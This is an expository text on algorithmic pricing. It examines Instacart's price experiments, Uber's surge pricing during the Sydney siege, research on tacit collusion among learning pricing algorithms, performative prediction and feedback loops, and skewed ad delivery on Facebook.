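*Same Cart Different Price*, a December 2025 study by Groundwork Collaborative, examined how deliberate price variation at the grocery delivery company Instacart looks to customers. Instacart bought the pricing software maker Eversight in 2022 and, according to the study, claimed that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%. Its website said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that each would see small price changes on only a few products. Together, these changes would create an "orthogonal array of data points", the independent variation that a seller of many products needs.

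Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, ran the study with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union. They recruited 437 people for five tests in September 2025, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In each test, participants added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart carts at the same time and sent screenshots. Four tests took place over video calls and one in a conference room. The team studied pick-up orders to exclude delivery costs, although in the Target tests participants entered the store as the delivery address. After removing incomplete and incorrect entries, the team analysed results from 193 people.

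About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. The highest price for those items averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The total price of a basket differed by about 7% on average. Shoppers also fell into groups whose members saw the same price for every item, and the Target in Saint Paul had seven such groups. This pattern is much more consistent with an experiment that assigns people to test groups than with prices that changed while people were shopping.

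Some tests appear to have varied only the advertised discount. At one Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

The study estimates that these differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, based on applying the 7% gap to Instacart's figure of $17,424 for annual grocery spending. A family would lose that much only if it were regularly placed in an expensive group instead of a cheap one. If families were randomly reassigned for each test, some of the gains and losses would cancel out.

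It is also hard to tell which price was the regular one. At a Seattle Safeway, 62% of participants saw the top price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. This could be described as a 23% surcharge for the majority or an 18% discount for a few. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, most participants got one of the two lowest basket totals. The study shows that prices differed, but not that the tests raised the average price.

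The study also did not find that Instacart charged particular kinds of people more. Price differences by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart were small and not statistically significant. The study could have missed a modest effect, because it had only 193 usable entries from a sample that does not represent the US population. But it does not support Kundu's claim, in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, that prices varied significantly with "customer profile".

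Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data in them, though food brands may use behavioural data to target discounts. It said ten retail partners ran such tests and retailers controlled their own prices. But Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs, and that it had itself been testing how large that charge should be.

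On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study appeared, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. The company says shoppers who order the same items from the same store at the same time now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts.

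Retailers can therefore still learn about demand, but less precisely. When a company shows several egg prices in one store at once, the weather, the stock and competitors' prices are the same for every shopper, so a difference in sales comes from price or chance. Comparisons between stores also pick up differences in neighbourhood and competition. Varying prices within one store was the best way to isolate the effect of price, but customers also found it the most unfair. Shoppers who saw the higher prices paid for information that went to the retailer, without knowing it or being able to refuse. In the theory, small price deviations keep the seller's losses from exploration low, but the theory does not include shoppers' losses.

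How much the software learned by itself remains unclear. Instacart's chief executive said in 2024 that its algorithms helped find where customers were more sensitive to price and set prices accordingly, so the company was estimating demand. On its website, the company also promised growth through "dynamic pricing". But in a statement reported by CBS (2025), Instacart said that the tests were not dynamic pricing and that prices "never change in real time". The results of a randomised experiment can go into an automatic pricing rule or to a manager who then sets the price, and the shoppers' screenshots don't show which happened here.

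Regulators may be able to find out how companies use these pricing tools. In a letter announced in January 2026, the New York Attorney General asked Instacart for details of its automated tools and experiments, and warned of a possible breach of the state's disclosure law (*Attorney General James Demands Answers from Instacart about Algorithmic Pricing*). A House of Representatives committee has also requested documents from Instacart, Uber and other companies, according to Consumer Reports. In October 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing (FTC, 2026). The nine include Instacart and Uber, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (2026).

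### Reading demand correctly and still charging the wrong price

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people rushed to leave the area, fares on the ride-hailing service Uber rose to four times their earlier level, according to CNNMoney (2014). NDTV's *Uber in Damage Control Mode After Hiking Prices Amid Sydney Siege* (2014) reports fares of more than A$100.

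*An Apology* (Curran, 2014) gives the Uber Sydney team's explanation. Surge pricing, the company's term for these increases, starts automatically when requests exceed the supply of cars, and the higher fare is meant to attract more drivers. More people were requesting rides that morning, so fares rose. The team said leaving surge pricing on at first was "the wrong decision". Uber then offered free rides out of the area and refunded the higher fares.

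The algorithm's objective was incomplete because it balanced requests against cars without accounting for why people were making the requests. Nothing in this account suggests that it misjudged demand, since far more people did want to leave than there were cars to carry them. Better estimates or more exploration would not have fixed the objective. A system that had learned exactly how much frightened people would pay could have charged them even more, and its regret would have looked lower.

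A surge fare attracts drivers and affects who gets the available cars. If 400 people want a ride and there are 100 cars, a fare high enough to cut requests to 100 means the cars go to the people most able and willing to pay, who may not be the ones in most danger. Capping the fare removes that problem, but it may attract fewer drivers. A company can separate the two effects by charging riders the normal fare, paying drivers the higher one and covering the difference.

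Uber's description of surge pricing fits a controller, which does not have to learn. Uber may have used past data to decide how sharply fares should rise, but did not mention this in its apology. The Sydney fares therefore came from an automatic system with an incomplete objective, and there is no good evidence that online learning contributed to them.

According to The Conversation, a site that publishes commentary by academics, Uber's prices had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and after criticism the company announced that it would cap prices in emergencies. Uber did not apply this cap during the Sydney siege. Afterwards, its Sydney team said that the company was working to standardise a global policy for disasters and emergencies.

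An emergency cap works only if something switches it on. In Sydney, surge pricing started automatically, but someone had to recognise the emergency and intervene. Mumbrella's *Uber apologises over Sydney Siege price surge* reports that the head of Uber's Australian business admitted the company was not quick enough. A permanent ceiling on the surge multiplier would avoid this delay, because it would apply before anyone knew why demand had jumped. But it would also apply on an ordinary New Year's Eve, when a higher fare might bring out more drivers without doing any harm.

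## Do competing pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

The two sellers in the previous section who ignored each other both ended up charging $25, the price a cartel would have picked. At that price each earns $1,250 a day, compared with $1,200 at the competitive price of $20.

Sellers can also reach $25 through tacit collusion, in which each keeps its price high, without any agreement, because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. A seller that cut to $20.83 while the other stayed at $25 would earn about $1,302 that day, a gain of $52. If the other then charged $20 for two days, the first seller would lose at least $100, which is more than it gained. The sellers who ignored each other don't face this threat, so they could profit from a cut, but they don't know that.

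Research on pricing algorithms usually reports the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. If both sellers charged $22, each would earn $1,232, and Δ would be 32/50, or 64%. The sellers who ignored each other score 100%, so a high profit gain is not proof of collusion.

### Two programs that remember the last prices

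Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn tacit collusion by themselves. They simulated two firms selling similar products that cost them 1 per unit. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each firm's prices were set by a Q-learning program, the same method the simulated bidders used in the section on auctions. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

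Each of these programs stores both prices from the previous period. Without this memory, it could not detect a rival's price cut and punish it. The program keeps a separate estimate of the long-term payoff from every price after every possible pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged. It uses the same rule and the same kind of learning rate α as the bidders' programs, except that max Q is now the highest estimate for the new pair of prices. The discount factor δ, which is the weight on future payoffs, was 0.95.

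The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually stop doing so. The probability of a random price in period t is e^(−βt). In the main experiment β was 0.000004, so a program still chose at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

Calvano and colleagues treated a run as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs met this condition, after between 400,000 and several million periods. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs of each, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, so each firm earned about 44% more than under competition. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

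Two checks suggest that the programs were not simply failing to find lower prices. When δ was 0.35, so that later punishment hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 16%. When the programs had no memory, the gain was only slightly larger than the coarse list of prices alone could produce.

More competition reduced the gain to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In the tests with two or three firms, the gain fell most when one firm entered and left the market at random. This pushed it below 60% and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

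Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original code from Fortran into Python and again found profit gains of 70% to 90%, with a price war after one seller cut its price. This makes it less likely that the original result came from a programming error. But the replication used the same algorithm in the same market, so it can't show whether other algorithms in other markets would behave this way.

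### The forced price cut

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both set prices as they had learned to.

When two pricing programs have settled on a price of 1.78, each firm earns about 0.32 a period. If one firm cuts to 1.62 and the other does not move, the first earns about 0.35. In the next period, the other program cuts its price by about 13%, to 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. If both firms then charge 1.54, each earns about 0.25, so the firm that cut first has gained 0.03 and then lost 0.07. In most cases, prices take five to seven periods to return to their old level. On average, cutting the price from 1.78 reduced a firm's total discounted profit by 3% to 4%. Across all runs of the main experiment, the most tempting cut was unprofitable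 more than 95% of the time.

After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop is consistent with punishment but not with a system merely drifting back to its resting point.

They also worked out the best possible reply to each trained program and compared it with the strategy its rival had learned. In about half of the runs in the main experiment, both programs were playing a best reply. On average, a program's long-term profit was only 0.2% lower than a best reply would have earned.

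### The case against alarm

Calvano and colleagues concluded that their findings should probably worry competition authorities. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the same algorithm in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and disagreed.

Much of their case concerns how long the programs take to learn. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a dollar earned in period 165 is worth about a fiftieth of a cent at the start. Everything the firm earns after that adds less than 0.1% to the total that the program is supposed to maximise, yet the programs take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. In the first 165 periods, a program chooses at random more than 164 times on average.

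Random pricing pays well in this market only because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one. Two programs that always chose at random would earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition, which is a profit gain of about 50%. With a list of prices centred on the competitive price, they would earn only 0.172. Random pricing does not explain the 85% profit gain in the main experiment, because Calvano and colleagues measured profits after exploration had almost stopped. But since random pricing earns this much, a firm that discounted future profits as heavily as its program does would have no reason to wait for the 85%.

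A discount factor (δ) of 0.95 seems unrealistic for a fast-moving online market. If the programs changed prices every ten minutes, profits more than about 28 hours away would be nearly worthless to them, and few firms discount the future so steeply. But when δ was raised towards 1 in a simplified market with only two prices, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that the estimates then have to rise too far before exploration fades. Making exploration fade more slowly did not prevent the fall, and it slowed learning. Even at the original δ, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to finish at a typical setting, which would be 16 years at ten minutes per period.

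The two-price market is also small enough to inspect every strategy. A program chooses the high or the low price in each of four situations, so it has only 16 possible strategies. In 1,000 runs with δ at 0.95, about 43% ended with both programs following a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing had some other cause.

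Their strongest objection concerns the forced price cut. They construct two strategies that produce the telltale pattern of a price war and recovery but are not an equilibrium. The table shows the outcome when each firm in turn has to cut its price in period 1. The right-hand half, where firm 2 makes the cut, follows from the same strategies.

| Period | Firm 1 (firm 1 cuts) | Firm 2 (firm 1 cuts) | Firm 1 (firm 2 cuts) | Firm 2 (firm 2 cuts) |
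|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | High | High |
| 1 | Low | High | High | Low |
| 2 | Low | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | High | High | High |

When firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 seems to punish it, so a test of firm 1 alone would suggest collusion. But when firm 2 cuts its price, firm 1 does not respond. Firm 2 could undercut in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.3375, but its program has not learned to do this.

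The example proves that the price pattern alone is not enough evidence. It weakens the original experiment less than it first appears to, because firm 2 gives up about 8% of its profit, while the programs of Calvano and colleagues gave up 0.2% on average, so a typical run can't have contained a mistake this large. Some runs still could have, and den Boer and colleagues are right that nobody had counted how many runs met a formal definition of punishment.

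They published a revised version online in *Management Science* in June 2026. In its abstract, given in Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), they stress that the simulated firms all use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, start at the same moment, and keep using the algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule that the researchers tried does better. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate all this, which would make them an ordinary cartel. The researchers leave open whether some other algorithm could be a real threat, and accept that firms may use pricing software to run a deliberate cartel.

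A firm might avoid the long learning period by training its program in a simulation before using it on customers. Calvano and colleagues tested part of this idea by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but even a tenth of several hundred thousand periods is a long time for a shop.

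The critique makes a good case that no sensible firm would choose this algorithm to earn collusive profits. Customers would still pay too much if firms chose it for another reason and ran it long enough.

### Faster learners and mixed markets

Table-based Q-learning is slow because it updates one estimate at a time. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so a single result can change the estimates for many similar situations. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) tested two widely used deep methods, PPO and DQN, in three simulated markets with two firms each. These programs generally settled closer to the competitive price than table-based Q-learners did.

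Prices above the competitive level were also rarer when PPO competed with DQN than when competitors used the same algorithm. When either faced a Q-learner that had already finished training, it quickly earned more than the Q-learner. A firm whose rival uses Q-learning therefore has a reason to adopt a newer algorithm such as PPO or DQN, and high prices may fall as a result.

More information can have the same effect. Den Boer and colleagues report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that Q-learners reached competitive prices if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. The simulated bidders in first-price auctions likewise stopped underbidding once they received full feedback. A real seller, though, sees only the result of the price it charged, so it would need a model of demand to estimate what it would have earned at other prices.

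Many practical pricing tools are simpler than either method. A bandit algorithm tracks how well each price has done and ignores the rival's last price, so it can't punish a rival for cutting its price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, studies what happens when such algorithms compete. It proves that prices end up at or close to the competitive level if identical sellers use "mean-based" algorithms and either demand is linear or every customer buys from the cheapest seller. A mean-based algorithm almost never chooses a price whose average profit so far is clearly worse than another's.

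In their simulations, most other bandit algorithms did the same. The exception was upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average profit of any price it has seldom tried and picks the price with the highest total. High prices lasted when a few sellers all used identical versions of UCB. Prices were much lower with more than three sellers, and high prices disappeared quickly when one seller used a different algorithm.

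UCB makes no random choices, which probably explains the exception. If two copies start alike and see nearly the same results, they try the same prices at the same times. Neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other, because whenever it tries a lower price, its rival does too. This is the same mistake that led the two sellers to $25. Bichler and colleagues discuss earlier work by Hansen and colleagues, which found this correlated exploration when the sellers' results contained little noise. A little randomness in either program, or unpredictable customers, may be enough to prevent it.

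### High prices without threats

Computer scientists including Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Aaron Roth have shown that a regulator could not prevent high prices just by requiring algorithms that cannot make threats, because algorithms can reach high prices without them. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes their work.

Their starting point is a guarantee stricter than the ordinary no-regret property. A learner has no swap regret if, over a long run, it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one action with another, such as charging $20 each time it charged $30. In symbols,

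max_φ Σ r_t(φ(a_t)) − Σ r_t(a_t)

grows more slowly than the number of rounds, where φ is any rule that maps each action to a replacement. In 2024 Jason Hartline and two graduate students applied earlier results in game theory to pricing and showed that if all sellers use such learners, prices end up competitive.

Arunachaleswaran and Collina then showed that the best way to compete against one of these learners is to pick prices at random from a fixed distribution and never react to anything. Even so, the most profitable distribution puts a lot of probability on very high prices.

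Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each round one customer buys from the cheaper seller, paying at most $10. Seller A charges $10 in 70% of rounds and a random price between $6 and $9 in the rest, with every price in that range equally likely. Seller B is a learner. If B charges $9.99, it makes the sale in 70% of rounds and earns about $7 a round on average. If it charges $5.99, it always makes the sale but earns only $5.99. No price in between earns more than $9.99 does, so B learns to charge $9.99. A undercuts B in the other 30% of rounds and earns an average of $2.25 a round across all rounds. The customer pays about $9.24 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to zero.

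In this example, B does much better than A. With the distributions the researchers found, the two sellers earn almost the same, and neither can gain by switching algorithms while the other keeps its own. Many different distributions lead to high prices, so the exact probabilities don't matter much.

Hartline does not regard this as collusion, because one seller's choice alone produces the result. He would allow only algorithms without swap regret, and he and his colleagues have a method for checking this property without seeing the code. Seller A would fail the check. But Roth points out that A may simply be naive, and that using a poor pricing strategy has not been illegal in the past.

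### Human sellers, petrol stations and language models

People also collude tacitly, so even a convincing simulation of algorithms colluding doesn't show whether they make collusion worse. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put humans and Q-learning programs in the same small market. Sellers could set any whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit at the lowest price, as long as it was no more than 4.

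In experimental markets with two sellers, two algorithms kept prices higher than two people did, while an algorithm and a person together did about the same as two people. With three sellers, a market with one algorithm and two people was more competitive than a market with only people. Prices could exceed those in all-human markets when most sellers used algorithms, especially if the people were inexperienced. The algorithms had finished learning before they met any people and then followed fixed strategies. The results therefore apply to firms that train a pricing program and then freeze it. An algorithm that keeps learning online might adapt to the people it meets.

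The main field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied the spread of pricing algorithms among German petrol stations. They could not observe the software, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from changes in how those stations set prices. According to Werner's summary of the published study, margins in markets with two or three stations rose as competing stations both began to use an algorithm. Deng and colleagues cite an average rise of 9% in a station's margin, but this figure comes from a 2020 draft.

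That pattern fits tacit collusion and agrees with Werner's two-seller experiments, but it also fits other explanations. Algorithms may predict demand better, or a station may use one to commit itself to following a rival's price, which gives the rival less reason to cut. Stations that buy from the same software developer may also have similar pricing. Some stations counted as adopters probably did not adopt an algorithm, since a station can change its pricing habits for other reasons.

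The petrol software probably did not learn online. Werner describes the reported petrol algorithms as neural networks that rely on existing datasets and do not learn by interacting with a market. The petrol study is therefore good evidence that automated pricing can reduce competition, but weak evidence that programs learn to collude by trial and error.

Nobody knows how many sellers use algorithms that could learn to keep prices high. In a survey of third-party pricing tools that Werner cites, providers described 27% of the tools as using self-learning algorithms, and 44% of providers said they used less sophisticated methods such as fixed rules. Some large companies use reinforcement learning, and researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba have reported that a form of Q-learning did better than the company's earlier pricing methods.

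Ye (2025) notes in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in experiments that pricing agents built on large language models could sustain collusion without explicit instructions. Such agents might avoid the long learning period, because their models have already absorbed a lot of text about price wars and may not need to discover retaliation by trial and error. Two rivals could also easily buy the same commercial model, whereas they would be unlikely to choose identical Q-learning settings by chance. These two differences weaken two of the objections that den Boer and colleagues raise against Q-learning. But a language model that adapts by reading past prices in its prompt usually keeps its weights fixed, so it is not an online learner.

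### Collusion or failure to learn?

Some researchers, including Bichler and colleagues, use "algorithmic collusion" for any lasting high prices that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Customers pay the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long the prices are likely to last. A firm that discovers it could earn more by undercutting its rival will probably replace its software, while a firm whose rival would retaliate has a reason to keep it.

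Researchers therefore learn most by checking whether a price cut would raise a firm's profit once its rival has reacted. A researcher with access to both programs can freeze them, calculate each one's most profitable response to the other, and compare it with what the program does. If a program charges a high price although undercutting would earn more over time, it has failed to learn. If the rival's reaction would wipe out the gain, the threat of that reaction sustains the high price. The researcher has to test both firms, as the two-price example showed. Den Boer and colleagues would also test permanent price changes, since a program may react differently to a cut that lasts.

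Removing the programs' memory of past prices gives a second test, because a program can't punish a price cut it has no record of. Ye did this in a market where demand varied and both sellers could observe its current level. When the programs put less weight on the future, they learned to charge more in slumps than in booms, as the theory of collusion predicts, since undercutting is most profitable when demand is high. Without a memory of prices, all of these runs ended at the competitive price. When the programs put a lot of weight on the future, they charged more in booms, and they could sustain this without any memory of prices, so this pattern can't depend on punishment.

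The evidence on the original experiment is mixed. Calvano and colleagues found only small gains for programs without memory, but Ye cites simulations by Lambin in which such programs did reach high prices in the same kind of market. Ye also reports that Asker and colleagues found high prices among Q-learners that gave the future no weight, so the threat of retaliation could not have deterred them from cutting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that the results differ because some programs explore mechanically and others at random, and that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. Mechanical exploration and genuine collusion probably both contribute to high prices, in proportions that depend on the settings.

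None of these tests is possible with price records alone. An outsider can see that margins rose after two competing petrol stations adopted pricing software, and may even see one station cut its price and the other follow. But both may have been reacting to cheaper oil. To find out whether one cut caused the other, someone would have to run the stations' own software and change one price while keeping everything else the same.

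## How do a system's own decisions distort what it learns next?

Competing pricing programs change each other's data, but a system can also change its own, even without competitors. When a fraud filter blocks a payment or a seller settles on one price, that limits which results the system can later learn from. A decision can also change what people do. In both cases, the system learns from data it helped to produce, which researchers call a feedback loop.

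### Predictions that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments then make default more likely.

Unlike the bank's prediction, which confirms itself, some predictions prevent the outcome they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients are likely to be readmitted and give them extra care. If the care works, the patients stay well and the predictions look wrong. The model has then caused concept drift. Retraining, the usual response to drift, produces a new model that changes the data again.

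Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from using that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss (a measure of its error) on an example z. Each retraining picks the model that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

θ_(t+1) = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would itself produce:

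- stable: θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)
- optimal: θ_O = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may never converge.

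Suppose the model predicts a single number, θ, and the data it then sees average 1 + eθ. With squared error, retraining sets the new prediction to that average, and the condition for repeated retraining to converge becomes e < 1.

| Times retrained | Prediction, e = 0.5 | Prediction, e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

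When e is 0.5, each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 2. When e is 1.2, the stable prediction is −5, but each retraining increases the prediction's distance from it by 20%.

Smaller updates only slow the divergence. An online learner that moved a fifth of the way towards the new average at each step would still diverge, at 4% a step. Penalising large moves away from the previous weights, as Bing's engineers did, would also slow the divergence without stopping it. A penalty on large predictions can stop it, but introduces an error. If the loss includes half the square of the prediction, the model with e at 1.2 settles on a prediction of 3.33 while the data average 5.

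The stable and optimal predictions coincide in this example, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, restated here for a shop, shows the difference. Suppose 60% of one group of customers and 40% of another, equally large group would buy a product. The shop promotes the product to likely buyers, which moves each group's true rate away from 50% by a fifth of the gap between the predicted rate and 50%. The stable model predicts 62.5% and 37.5%, which match the resulting true rates. The optimal model predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, although the true rates are then 63.3% and 36.7%.

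The optimal model has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.2333 against 0.2344, because its exaggerated predictions make the groups differ more, which makes purchases easier to predict. An ad auction that multiplied these predictions by bids would charge the wrong prices. A company that minimises prediction error can therefore get a badly calibrated model. The calculation also doesn't measure whether customers are better off.

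*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that retraining can also go wrong if the data change abruptly in response to the model's predictions. Suppose fraudsters use a tactic only while the model predicts a fraud rate below 50% for it. If the model predicts 0%, they all use the tactic, and the retrained model predicts 100%. They then abandon it, the next model predicts 0%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

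The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is false when the market also changes for other reasons. To check the condition, a company would have to estimate ε by deploying different models and comparing the data that follow.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

A feedback loop can get out of control even when no program in it learns. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that used copies started at $35.54, while the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

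Eisen worked out the pattern by watching the prices, and Adweek quotes it from his blog. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, the two steps raised prices by about 27% a day.

Over ten such days, the price rises from $2,198,177.95 to $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates that peak to 18 April, when profnath noticed it. At the same rate, a copy priced at $35.54 would have reached the peak in about eight weeks.

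Neither seller's program learned. Both multipliers stayed fixed, and nothing in the pattern suggests that either program used sales data. Both programs were simple controllers that followed set rules. Amazon sellers can use third-party software to set such rules, for example to always charge $1 less than a competitor (Hern, 2012, *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*).

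The arithmetic is still the same as in the retraining example with e at 1.2. Prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. If bordeebook had charged 0.1% more than profnath instead of 27% more, prices would have drifted slowly down. A price ceiling on either program would have ended the escalation, whatever multiplier the other seller used.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

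In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by which part of the process a decision changes. The speech recognition and news examples below are theirs, and the other three apply their scheme to advertising, fraud detection and pricing.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
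| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them, so it gets less of their speech to train on |
| Individual | What people are actually like | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The facts on record about a person | Advertising: a click enters a user's history and brings up similar ads |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Fraud detection: a blocked payment never gets a label |
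| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | Pricing: an airline releases more cheap seats, sells fewer full-fare ones and forecasts weaker full-fare demand |

One system can contain several of these loops. Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial loops, in which people react strategically to the decisions. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit lines to improve a credit score without becoming better able to repay.

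Feedback loops can reduce errors or make them worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users from two groups, whose average interest in an item was 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and the feature loop removed this error as the system recorded more clicks. These results depend on the rules of the simulation, and real users might not leave after one missed recommendation.

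Pagan and colleagues argue that asking where a feedback loop settles is more useful than asking whether it is "positive", meaning that it amplifies changes. A positive loop does not always grow forever, since a predicted click rate, for example, cannot exceed 100%, but it can still settle at a bad result.

### Ads that never get a chance

Suppose a search company gives its single ad slot to the ad with the highest predicted click rate. All bids are equal, and an established ad gets clicks on 2% of its displays. The model predicts a click rate of 3% for new ad A, whose true rate is 1%, and 1% for new ad B, whose true rate is 3%.

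Ad A wins the slot, gets about ten clicks per thousand displays and soon drops out as its prediction falls. Ad B would have been the best of the three, but it never appears, so it produces no data of its own to correct its prediction. The two errors were equally large at the start, but the system corrects only the overestimate. This is an ML model loop, like the one that blocked payments create.

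The prediction for an ad might improve because the model learns from similar ads, but this also makes the ad's early displays depend heavily on how the system classifies it.

### Job ads that reach mostly men or mostly women

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested how Facebook distributes ads when the advertiser does not target a particular sex or race. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which appeared millions of times. With identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

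Part of the skew came from the market. The same ad reached over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one. This suggests that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget can exclude some of them without meaning to, even if the click model makes no errors.

Another part came from Facebook's estimate of who would find an ad relevant. To separate this estimate from users' reactions, the team made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the ads still reached significantly different audiences. Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and directed the ads accordingly from the start.

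This rules out the ad's own clicks as the main cause of that skew. Facebook could have learned the association from earlier ads, and Ali and colleagues say platforms use past responses to decide who sees future ads. But the study measured skew without testing whether skewed delivery makes the next model more skewed. It also covered the team's own ads, which were not a representative sample of job and housing ads.

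Later audits have used a similar method. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) explains why researchers run ads in pairs. If fewer white people are online on the day the ads run, both ads reach a larger share of Black users, so researchers attribute only the difference between the two ads' audiences to the platform's algorithm.

According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed to build a special delivery system after the US housing department sued it over skewed ads. This Variance Reduction System covers housing, employment and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. For each group g, it compares the group's share of the ad's displays, d_g, with its share of all recent ad displays among eligible users, q_g:

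variance = ½ Σ |q_g − d_g|.

If women receive 60% of an ad's displays and their eligible share is 50%, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids for particular users to reduce the difference. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, this is a balancing loop added to the usual ad system. It adjusts bids, so it does not directly correct the relevance estimate that helped cause the skew. Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 displays must have a gender variance of 10% or less.

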